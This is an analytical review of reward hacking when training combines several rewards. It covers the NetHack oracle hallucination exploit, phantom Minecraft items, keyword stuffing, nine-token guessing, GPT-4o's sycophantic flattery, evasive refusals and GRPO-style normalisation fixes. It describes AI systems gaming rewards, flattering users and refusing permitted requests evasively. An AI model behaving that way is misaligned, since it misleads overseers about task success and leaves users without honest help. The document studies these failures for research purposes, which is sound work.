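The agent succeeded at the oracle task much more consistently when the preferences came from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than when they came from the 13-billion or 7-billion versions. Nearly all the successes the researchers inspected came from hallucination, so the largest model, though better at judging NetHack play, probably led the agent to exploit the flaw more.

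Two further experiments each changed one part of the setup. In the first, the researchers reworded the prompt for the language model. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages", requested a comment on uncertainty, and asked which message showed "improvement" instead of "progress". The check was still flawed, but the agent trained on the resulting sum went down through the dungeon to look for the real oracle. In the second, they kept the original prompt and changed the check so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still succeeded, though less often.

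| Check for the oracle | Prompt behind the learned reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| original | no learned reward | no successes |
| none | original | competent play, oracle not found |
| original | original | about 30% success, nearly all by hallucination |
| original | reworded | agent goes down to find the oracle |
| hallucinations excluded | original | some success, at a lower rate |

With the corrected check, an agent trained on the learned reward alone also did slightly better than the baselines. So "never" in the original comparison may really mean "hardly ever", which makes little difference to the argument.

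The result with the reworded prompt is a problem for anyone who hopes to screen reward terms separately. The researchers compared the two prompts on the task of maximising the game score and found no significant difference, either with the learned reward alone or with the score added. A developer who had tested both prompts this way would have had no reason to prefer one to the other, even though only one of them led to hallucination in the oracle task.

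### Was the task reward defective all along?

A sceptic could say that the combination of rewards is not to blame. The check was always inaccurate, and it seemed accurate only because the agent trained on it was too unskilled to expose the flaw. A sufficiently skilled agent might have discovered the yellow mold under the task reward alone, which would make this ordinary reward hacking that took a while to appear.

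Much of this is right. The task reward is 50 whether the oracle is real or hallucinated, and the first level is less dangerous than the ones below, so a perfect optimiser of the task reward alone might well choose to hallucinate. That makes this a weaker example than the delivery van in the last section, where only the sum of the two rewards sends the van across the field, however good the route planner is. The NetHack failure counts as compositional for the agents in the experiment, but it might not for a perfect optimiser.

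The second reward still matters despite this objection. Under the reworded prompt, the agent was competent and the check was still faulty, but the agent looked for the real oracle. Competence and a loophole were therefore not enough to produce the exploit. The exploit also depended on which skills and habits the learned reward encouraged, and on which of the two ways to succeed the agent found first.

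One could test the objection by taking the agent trained on the learned reward alone, switching that reward off, and continuing training on the task reward. If the agent then learned to hallucinate, the sceptic would be right that a skilled agent is enough to make the task reward fail. If it learned to go down the dungeon, or forgot how to survive before it learned anything new, keeping the learned reward on would look more important.

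The sceptic's point matters for testing because the task reward's clean record meant only that the agent had never triggered the check. A tester should therefore ask how many successes there were to inspect. By a standard rule of thumb, if n randomly chosen successes include no tricks, the true share of tricks is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 clean successes the limit is about 1%, but with no successes the rule gives no limit. The limit also applies only to the agent that produced those successes, since a more capable agent may reach parts of the game that the first never reached.

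Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, draw a similar lesson. They point out that earlier algorithms had not found the hallucination trick, and they advise researchers never to assume that an environment is free of such exploits. (They give the agent's success rate as 40%, where *Motif* reports about 30%.)

Another of their cases shows that more skill can also make an exploit disappear. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to imitate videos of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools, and then trained it further with rewards for obtaining particular items. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory even though the player hasn't made it. The reward program counted these phantom items,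 so the agent learned to produce a phantom crafting table. It then couldn't make a wooden pickaxe, which requires a real table.

A version of the agent with extra training on the first few minutes of human play did not have this problem. The OpenAI researchers thought it already had a firmer grasp of basic crafting. An agent that can regularly make advanced tools also loses more than it gains from a phantom table, because it gives up all the later rewards. A test on a weak agent can therefore understate or overstate the risk for a stronger one. The oracle check looked safe until the agent improved, whereas the Minecraft reward caused trouble mainly while the agent was poor at the game.

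### Attempts to repeat the result

Few researchers have repeated the NetHack experiment. The closest attempt is *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), which reran *Motif*'s published code with newer Llama 3.1 models. It compared *Motif* with ONI, a new system in which a language model judges messages while the agent is learning. In five runs of each method, the task reward alone again failed completely on the oracle task, while the combined rewards succeeded. Unlike in the original experiment, an 8-billion-parameter judge did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter one.

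A much cruder reward did nearly as well on the oracle task as the rewards based on a language model, provided that it too was divided by the number of times a message had appeared. It uses numerical representations of word meanings to compare each message with a sentence describing the goal, and gives more reward for a closer match. This method captures so little meaning that "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and the opposite instruction produced nearly identical agents. So a second reward can apparently make success possible without containing much knowledge of the game.

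The paper confirms the part of the original finding that the task reward needs help from a second reward, but not that this help leads to the same exploit. It mentions that earlier work found reward hacking in the oracle task, but it gives success rates without reporting how many of the successes were hallucinated.

### An added reward for visual evidence

More recent work on language models gives a different kind of example, in which the added reward has its own loophole. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which reviews how developers manage reinforcement-learning runs, describes two such cases. In one, by Sun and Kazakov, a model answered questions by looking up facts in a database and received a reward when items from the database appeared in its answer. The model could earn this reward by making one query, copying an item into the answer and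 stopping.

The other case is a larger experiment on models that answer questions about images. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained four sizes of the Qwen3-VL model, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. The model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The basic reward for the experiment was

R = 0.5·b + k + g

Here b scores the decision to answer or refuse, k rises with the share of a reference answer's words that the response contains, and g covers length and repetition. To encourage the model to use the image, the researchers then added a reward for visual evidence:

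R′ = R + 0.5·e − 0.8·h

Before training, another model listed the things visible in each image, 19 on average. The bonus e is 1.5 times the square root of the share of listed things that the response mentions. The penalty h is twice the share of content words that appear neither in the list nor in the reference answer. Because of the square root, the first few mentions add the most to the bonus. A response that names just one of 19 things earns 23% of the maximum bonus, whether or not the mention is relevant to the question.

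A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged responses to 320 test questions and labelled as "hacking" those that ignored the question or image, refused needlessly, or were safe-looking but unhelpful. The share of such responses was higher with the evidence reward at every model size:

| Model size (parameters) | Without evidence reward | With keyword-based evidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.5% | 27.7% |
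| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 11.9% | 14.1% |

These differences are small. A gap of 2.2 percentage points is seven responses out of 320, and chance could easily produce a gap that size. All four gaps point the same way, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation, but the four models answered the same questions, so the results are not fully independent. The clearest difference appeared when the researchers added borderline questions to training and testing. The smallest model's rate was then 30.6% without the evidence reward and 36.7% with it, a gap of about 31 responses out of 512.

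Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to keyword stuffing, in which a model mentions things in the image to collect the bonus without reasoning about them. This is plausible, but the hacking rate doesn't measure keyword stuffing directly, because the judge's instructions cover only generic answers and excessive caution. Keyword checks also aren't always harmful. The term k is a keyword check, and the smallest model's hacking rate fell from 42.6% to 25.5% when R replaced an earlier reward that lacked k. That change also altered the scores for answering and refusing, so k may not account for the whole drop.

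The researchers also tried a more careful check on questions about charts, replacing the two keyword terms with a verdict from Qwen3-VL-235B on whether the image supported the response. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that a reward for visual evidence helps if the check is reliable and does harm if it is not. But they changed the task along with the check, from safety questions to charts, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The same model also judged the responses during training and evaluated them afterwards, so some of the improvement may reflect training towards that judge's preferences. A fairer comparison would use both checks on the same questions and a different judge, or people, for the final evaluation.

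The visual-evidence case is not an established compositional failure by the test in the first section. The comparison has no run on the evidence terms alone, and a model that optimised only those terms would have a strong incentive to list the contents of the image. The fault is probably in the added term itself. In NetHack, by contrast, the learned reward had no known connection with hallucination, and the researchers discovered the trick only by watching the agent play.

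## What has gone wrong when language models were trained on several rewards?

In the NetHack experiments, a language model judged messages while a separate agent played the game. When the language model is the one being trained, the usual problem is that some reward terms are much easier to earn than others, and training steers the model towards the easy ones. An engineer's account of a failed run describes this in detail, and controlled experiments have produced the same pattern. OpenAI has also blamed a combination of changes for a faulty update to ChatGPT, though the evidence for this is much thinner.

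### A search agent with five reward terms

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Its first reward was all-or-nothing, and progress stalled. Verma then switched to F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, but an agent that guesses from memory gets the same score as one that looks facts up if it is right just as often, even though the guesser will fail on facts it never memorised. Verma therefore added four reward terms that score how the agent works.

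| Reward term | What it scores | What it should discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | F1 overlap with the reference answer | wrong answers |
| Grounding | overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages | answering from memory |
| Cost | a deduction for searches and turns | needless searching |
| Redundancy | a deduction for similar queries | repeating a search |
| Action validity | a deduction for malformed search requests | broken tool calls |

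The total reward was a weighted sum, and it worked early in training. Around step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on an average of 26.8% of test questions, and its grounding was improving. By step 1000, the training score was about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1302, with outputs so long that the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1416.

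Verma's explanation is that the four added terms counted whether or not the answer was correct. The agent could gain grounding points by repeating words from a passage that didn't contain the answer, and it could avoid deductions by making few, varied and well-formed searches. In an invented example, grounding has a weight of 0.2 and each search deducts 0.1. A careful agent searches three times and scores 0.50 for correctness and 0.8 for grounding, so its reward is 0.50 + 0.16 − 0.30 = 0.36. A hasty agent searches once and scores 0.42 for correctness and 0.9 for grounding, so its reward is 0.42 + 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.50. Training would favour the hasty agent, although it is right less often.

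Verma describes an agent that learned to search a lot, but the timeline shows about one query per question at step 1000. The timeline fits the reward better, since a single query incurs little penalty and cannot duplicate another. Settling on one search could also explain the lost accuracy, because some test questions require two facts, and the agent can look up the second only after finding the first. In a separate experiment, Verma raised the agent's turn limit to four, and accuracy on such questions rose by about 15 percentage points. The link to the lost accuracy is an inference, because the timeline does not break accuracy down by question type.

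The agent probably did get worse, since the run soon collapsed altogether, but the size of the fall is also uncertain. The chapter on the collapse does not give the number of questions behind the two percentages. Elsewhere, Verma reports results on six benchmarks and says that early evaluations used about 36 questions from each. If these evaluations did the same, each had about 216 questions, and chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 8 points, more than the 6.9 observed. With 500 questions from each benchmark, the margin would be about 2 points, much smaller than the fall. Yet even at that size, two evaluations of the same later version of the agent gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not found out why.

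### What happened when Verma removed parts of the reward

Verma retrained the agent with parts of the system removed (an ablation) to find out what each part contributed. One run, which kept only the correctness term, also collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. The agent had begun to issue query after query, many of them nearly identical, without finding better evidence. Training on the sum of five terms had instead led the agent to search too little, if the timeline is right.

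Verma suggests that the extra terms kept training going for longer because they gave the model more to learn from. An update depends on differences between the scores of several attempts at the same question. If all the attempts earn the same F1, that term provides no direction, but the attempts may still differ in grounding or cost. This helps only if the terms vary separately. In another chapter, however, Verma attributes the failure of a different method, which normalised each reward separately, to correctness, grounding and cost moving together. The two explanations could both be right if the terms are related closely enough to hamper that method but still vary enough on their own to prolong training. Verma reports no correlations that would test this.

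After the second collapse, Verma concluded that the form of the reward was at fault, since a longer limit had not helped. Verma therefore introduced a correctness gate, which counts the added terms only to the degree that the answer is correct. But when Verma later removed the gate and went back to a plain sum, the agent did not collapse as the first one had, although its performance declined and it did worse than the gated version. By then the standard setup also included a change to the training update that keeps the model's outputs from becoming too uniform. The plain sum may therefore have caused the loss of accuracy without being enough to cause the collapse. This is consistent with Verma's summary of the ablations, in which Verma credits the gate with improving learning but not with preventing collapse.

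We cannot tell from the ablations which of the four added terms caused the damage. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without cost at about step 250, and the run without redundancy had not yet started. The test for compositional failure also requires training an agent on each added term alone, and Verma did not do this for any of the four. An agent rewarded only for grounding might well search once and copy a passage, and one penalised only for cost would not search at all. The case also falls outside *Motif*'s stricter definition of misalignment by composition, because the correctness reward did not produce acceptable behaviour by itself.

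All of this comes from one author, Verma, who used small models and mostly single runs. Verma calculates that scores vary so much between repeated runs that establishing a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 16 runs of each version.

### Experiments with easy and hard rewards

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied the same problem under more controlled conditions. They trained copies of the same model on the same mathematics problems for the same length of time and changed only how they used the rewards in training. The first reward was 1 for a correct final answer, and the second was 1 for a response of fewer than 200 tokens. Short correct solutions existed, so a response could earn both rewards. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct.

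| Training | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0%, 479 tokens on average | 7.6%, 497 tokens |
| Correctness only | 48.1%, 328 tokens | 63.4%, 310 tokens |
| Correctness plus brevity | 13.8%, 9 tokens | 22.0%, 9 tokens |

Nine tokens leave room for the word "Answer", a number and little else. In one example from Li and colleagues, the problem is to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. The smaller model works through the problem and correctly answers 4 when trained on correctness alone, but answers 1 without showing any work when trained on the sum.

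Because the two rewards are added together, guessing earns more on average than writing out a long solution. A solution of 200 tokens or more can earn at most 1 point, even if it is always correct. A bare guess always earns the point for brevity, and on the larger model it was also correct about one time in five, for an average of 1.2 points. A correct solution of under 200 tokens would earn 2 points, but a model that has begun to guess rarely produces one.

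A second experiment shows that the same weighted sum of rewards can work for one model and fail for another. The researchers imitated a faulty answer checker by adding a reward for any negative final answer, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. They gave correctness a weight of 0.9 and the flawed reward a weight of 0.1. The larger model was almost unaffected and solved 61.6% of problems within four attempts. The smaller model ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time and solved 4.0%.

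The smaller model scored poorly even on the total reward it was trained to maximise. Its answers were correct at most 3% of the time, so it earned about 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.13 per answer. The same model trained on correctness alone was right 31% of the time, which would have earned it at least 0.28 under the same weights. Training therefore failed to reach a much better policy that existed. Similarly, the robot stopped at 4 although the lowest point of the landscape was the goal. Choosing better weights is only part of the solution if training can end up so far from the best total.

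Li and colleagues found that models trained to write programs also sacrificed correctness for an easier reward. They first added a reward for programs that ran in less than 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs could do. The larger model then solved 35.0% of problems within four attempts, compared with 59.3% when trained on correctness alone and 45.9% before training. They also tried a limit of 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet. The smaller model then solved none of the problems, and 98.4% of its programs stopped almost immediately.

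Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the way the rewards are combined, and say they occur with legitimate rewards as well as flawed ones. Brevity is legitimate in that users may want it, and the token count measures it accurately. But a model rewarded only for brevity has no reason to write a solution, and Li and colleagues note that a trial run on such a reward may end with nine-token responses. So the short guesses are not a compositional failure by the test in the first section. It is more surprising that an equally weighted reward for correctness did so little to prevent them.

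In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's total reward rising while its accuracy fell. They rewarded the model equally for accuracy, correct format and keeping to a length limit, with a maximum of 1 point for each. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Subtracting accuracy from the total shows that the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. This gain of about 0.70 points more than offset the 0.17 points lost on accuracy.

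Yuan and colleagues explain why a model may not recover from this. Once most of its attempts are short, well formed and wrong, few groups of attempts contain a correct answer to learn from. But the outcome depends on the starting model. On three sets of competition problems, training with the equal sum lowered the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 55.9% to 37.5% and raised that of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 8.5% to 15.9%. The Qwen model had already learned to follow instructions and solved more than half of the problems, so its accuracy had further to fall. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

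### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

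OpenAI normally tested many small adjustments to training separately and then combined them in one model. This update included changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. In an "early assessment" published on 2 May, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. It believed that the changes had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

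A new reward can weaken an old one in this sense without changing any of its scores. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer wins on the primary reward alone. If feedback is added with weight w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.5w and 0.7 + 0.9w, and the flattering answer wins when w exceeds 0.75. The primary reward still scores the candid answer 0.3 higher, but that is no longer enough to offset the feedback reward. Similarly, in the three-option example in the second section, the first reward kept a harmful option from winning only until the developer added another reward.

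In this illustration, though, training on feedback alone would also favour flattery. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. If that tendency was strong enough, a model trained only on the thumbs signal would also have become sycophantic. By the test in the first section, the update would then be a case of one flawed term outweighing a sound one, not a compositional failure.

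When OpenAI says that the changes looked good individually, it means that it tested each one by adding it to an existing training process that already contained the primary reward, not by training a model on that change alone. A failure could still count as an effect of combination if the model stayed candid after any single change and became sycophantic only after several. But OpenAI's published evidence does not establish that this happened. Its pre-release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, and the finished update passed most of those checks. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Since these tests missed the sycophancy of the combined model, they could also have missed it in a model with only one of the changes.

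The most telling evidence came from expert testers, some of whom thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The testers' impressions support the claim that the combined model had a problem, but not any particular explanation of it. OpenAI reports no ablation that removes the thumbs signal or restores the primary reward's influence. It also says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither memory nor fresher data is a reward term, so any interaction may not have been between rewards.

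OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company knows far more about the training than it has published. But the case is weak public evidence that individually sound rewards can fail together. A more convincing test would measure sycophancy after adding each change separately to the previous version, and again after adding all of them together.

### A quirk that OpenAI traced to one reward

A later investigation gives an example of stronger evidence, which points to a single reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions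 of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creature words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Scoring matched answers with an individual reward let OpenAI connect the habit to that reward, which it did not do in its account of the sycophantic update.

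OpenAI applied the personality reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, yet mentions of goblins increased by almost the same proportion in samples without those instructions. Even a separate test of this reward would have missed that effect if it had covered only nerdy conversations. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so what it learns in one setting can carry over to the other. OpenAI also used some of the model's own answers as examples in later training, which could have reinforced the habit.

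OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it still had the habit.

### Evasive refusals and what replaced them

Rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an assistant trained on human judgements of both often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They traced the problem to the people who compared its answers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

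The resulting assistant was helpful with ordinary requests and evasive with sensitive ones. This was a poor compromise, since many people would have preferred it to explain its objection or offer safe help. But a harmlessness reward could produce evasion by itself, because refusing everything would satisfy it. When the two rewards are combined, the refusals still come from the harmlessness reward, and the helpfulness reward limits them to requests where the harmlessness reward is stronger.

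Developers have since tried to make the safe answer more useful. In its review of earlier research, *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that recent work has criticised training centred on refusals as shallow and brittle, and that a growing number of methods encourage explanations and safer alternatives. *ALTSTEER* tries to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model should refuse.

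OpenAI went further with a method it calls safe completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training based on the safety of the answer, whereas earlier training focused on the intent behind the request. The model first learns from examples of reasoning about the safety rules. A reward then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and credits both direct help and indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative.

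Switching between an all-or-nothing penalty and a graded one can change which answer scores highest. For example, a user might ask which household products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, but a few might want to hurt someone. An all-or-nothing check might deduct 2 points for anything that could contribute to harm, while a graded check would multiply the 2 points by the severity of the possible harm. The scores below are invented.

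| Answer | Helpfulness | Severity | Total with all-or-nothing penalty | Total with graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Warning about what to keep apart | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the all-or-nothing penalty, refusal scores highest and the warning scores lowest, because the warning incurs the full penalty and is less helpful than the instructions. With the graded penalty, the warning scores highest, even though the two rewards are still added together with the same weights. This suggests that some apparent conflicts between rewards are defects in how a reward scores intermediate cases.

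*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports that the method improved safety on dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful applications), made the remaining failures less severe, and made the models substantially more helpful. Part of the evidence comes from comparing GPT-5, which used the new method, with the earlier model o3. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence for the method. But these experiments tested the new examples and new rewards together, so they do not establish how much of the gain came from the graded penalty.

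### What the separate scores would have revealed

These cases need different kinds of monitoring. Plotting each reward separately is often enough to detect when a model neglects a hard reward for easier ones. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the total reward rose between steps 35 and 40 while the accuracy reward fell by almost two-thirds.

An old reward can be used to test whether a new one has overridden it. If OpenAI was right about the sycophantic update, the updated model's answers should have scored lower on the primary reward than the previous model's, at least on prompts that invited flattery. OpenAI could have checked this without retraining by scoring both models' answers with that reward, but its account does not report such a comparison. A lower score would have supported the diagnosis, while an unchanged score would have suggested that the primary reward had never done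 much to restrain sycophancy.

Evasive refusals are harder to spot in this way because both averages can look good. The refusals score well for harmlessness, and helpful answers to ordinary questions keep the average for helpfulness high. People can see the problem only if they separate the scores by type of request or read the refusals. The same was true of the goblins, most of which came from a setting that produced one response in forty.

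Zhang and colleagues recommend testing both the behaviour that a combination of rewards produces and the reliability of the check behind each reward. Most of the cases here support testing each check at least as strongly as testing the combination. The brevity, user-feedback and harmlessness rewards each had a weakness that training on that reward alone would probably have exposed. Li and colleagues did train on single rewards, for 300 steps each. In mathematics, the brevity and negative-answer rewards moved the models between 2.8 and 23 times as far from their original behaviour, per token, as the correctness reward did. A short trial of each reward could therefore have given a warning before anyone combined them.

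## How can the training algorithm distort a set of sound rewards?

The training algorithm converts reward scores into an update to the model, and this conversion can discard or distort what the reward terms measured. Two runs with identical rewards and weights can therefore produce models that behave differently.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Verma's search agent, like many recent language models, learned through a form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i earns a total reward Rᵢ, the weighted sum of its terms. GRPO then computes the answer's *advantage*:

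Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean of R) / (group standard deviation of R)

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A larger advantage changes the probability more, within a limit that keeps any single update small. If all answers in the group earn the same total, every advantage is zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on a common scale, but it also removes information about how far apart the answers' total rewards are. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is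 1.41. The advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71, so the model gets no stronger a training signal for meeting two goals than for meeting one.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two answers, the division preserves only the sign of the difference between their totals. In larger groups, it preserves the order of the answers and the relative gaps between them, but doubling every total still has no effect.

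### Normalising each reward first

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues developed at the chipmaker Nvidia, normalises each reward separately and adds the results afterwards:

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ · (rₖᵢ − group mean of rₖ) / (group standard deviation of rₖ)

In the example above, an answer that earns one reward still gets +0.71, but an answer that earns both gets +1.41, the sum of its two advantages. A final step then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

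The change also affects how answers within a group compare. In the following invented group, one answer is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and one is both long and wrong.

| Answer | Correct | Short | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO gives the first three answers equal credit because their totals are equal. GDPO gives A more credit because being correct is rarer in this group than being short. So a reward's influence under GDPO depends on both the weight the developer chose and the spread of scores in the group.

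GDPO does not recover every distinction. Suppose three answers each have a total reward of 1, but two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. The two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero for all three answers, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would separate them.

### Liu and colleagues' experiments

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5 models learned to make tool calls, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Liu and colleagues trained each version five times and tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. For the model with 3 billion parameters, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and correct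 formatting by 0.6.

A simpler fix would be to keep GRPO but stop dividing by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of ±0.5 and ±1 in the two-answer example. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the smaller model, the model reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the required format. This may be because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Without the division, differences in format reward stay small even when all the answers in a group are equally correct.

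In the second experiment, three models were trained on competition mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, earned almost all of the length reward within about 100 steps under both algorithms, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall after about 400 steps, and the longest responses grew much longer.

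After training, this model solved 29.4% of problems from the AIME competition with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons and exceeded the length limit less often in all 15. However, GDPO did not make the models better at AIME than they were before training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 29.8%, but 91.5% of its responses exceeded the limit, compared with 6.5% after GDPO.

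A third experiment, on programming, added a reward for code that runs without errors. With three rewards, models trained with the two algorithms passed similar shares of tests, but the GDPO model produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

The rewards were the same in each comparison, so any differences not due to chance must come from the algorithm. The experiments don't establish that GRPO's lost distinctions were the cause, since GDPO also changes how much each reward counts. The early dip in correctness happened under both algorithms, so it probably has more to do with the length reward being easy to earn.

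### Rewards the model has already mastered

Normalising rewards separately creates its own problem when a model almost always earns one of them. Suppose 15 of 16 answers keep to a length limit and half are correct. After normalisation, correct answers get +1 for correctness and wrong ones get −1. For length, the single long answer gets −3.87, because failures are now rare, and the others get +0.26 each. If the long answer is correct, its advantage is 1 − 3.87 = −2.87, while a short wrong answer gets −1 + 0.26 = −0.74. The update therefore discourages the long correct answer almost four times as strongly as each wrong one.

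Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, propose shrinking each reward's weight as the model masters it:

new weight = w·(1 − s)^γ

Here s is the reward's average over the batch, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest, and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO. If the batch has the same proportions as the group above, s is 0.94 for length and 0.5 for correctness. With γ = 0.75, the weights become 0.125 for length and 0.59 for correctness, and the long correct answer gets 0.59 × 1 − 0.125 × 3.87 = +0.11, so the update now encourages it.

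Wang and colleagues prove exactly when such a reversal occurs. Suppose the two rewards pull an answer's advantage in opposite directions and the mastered reward's pull is χ times as strong. The sign flips when γ passes

γ\* = ln χ / ln(b₂/b₁)

where b₁ and b₂ are the values of 1 − s for the mastered reward and the other one. In the example, γ\* is ln 3.87 / ln 8, or about 0.65.

In experiments with two or three rewards, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME problems, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 11.5% to 16.5%. Each result comes from a single training run. Responses exceeded the length limit more often than under GDPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons, though never more than 1.7% of the time.

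A low remaining shortfall doesn't always mean that a reward matters less. If a safety reward averages 0.98, the last 2% may contain the most serious failures, and this method would reduce their influence on the update. The weight grows again if the average falls, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't require the model to keep what it has learned. The opposite error is also possible, because the method will always treat a reward that can't reach its nominal maximum as unmastered.

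### Rewards that mature at different stages

In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on tool calls with GRPO and found that the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps. The format reward began to rise quickly only after that. They argue that small differences in a reward that has levelled off are mostly noise, which can hide the first signs of progress on another reward.

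The scores below match one of their examples. The model has nearly mastered the first reward, and answer A is the first answer to earn any of the second reward. The GDPO figures omit the final rescaling.

| Answer | First reward | Second reward | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | +0.32 | +1.73 |
| B | 1.00 | 0 | +1.63 | +0.84 | −0.56 |
| C | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
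| D | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

GRPO gives A no encouragement, because its lead of 0.03 over the average on the second reward cancels its deficit of 0.03 on the first. GDPO also ranks B above A. SAW instead weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

weight of reward k = CVₖ / (CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ)

The first reward has a coefficient of about 0.02 and the second about 1.73, so the second receives nearly 99% of the weight and A comes out on top. (SAW measures the coefficients over the whole batch. The example treats these four answers as the batch.)

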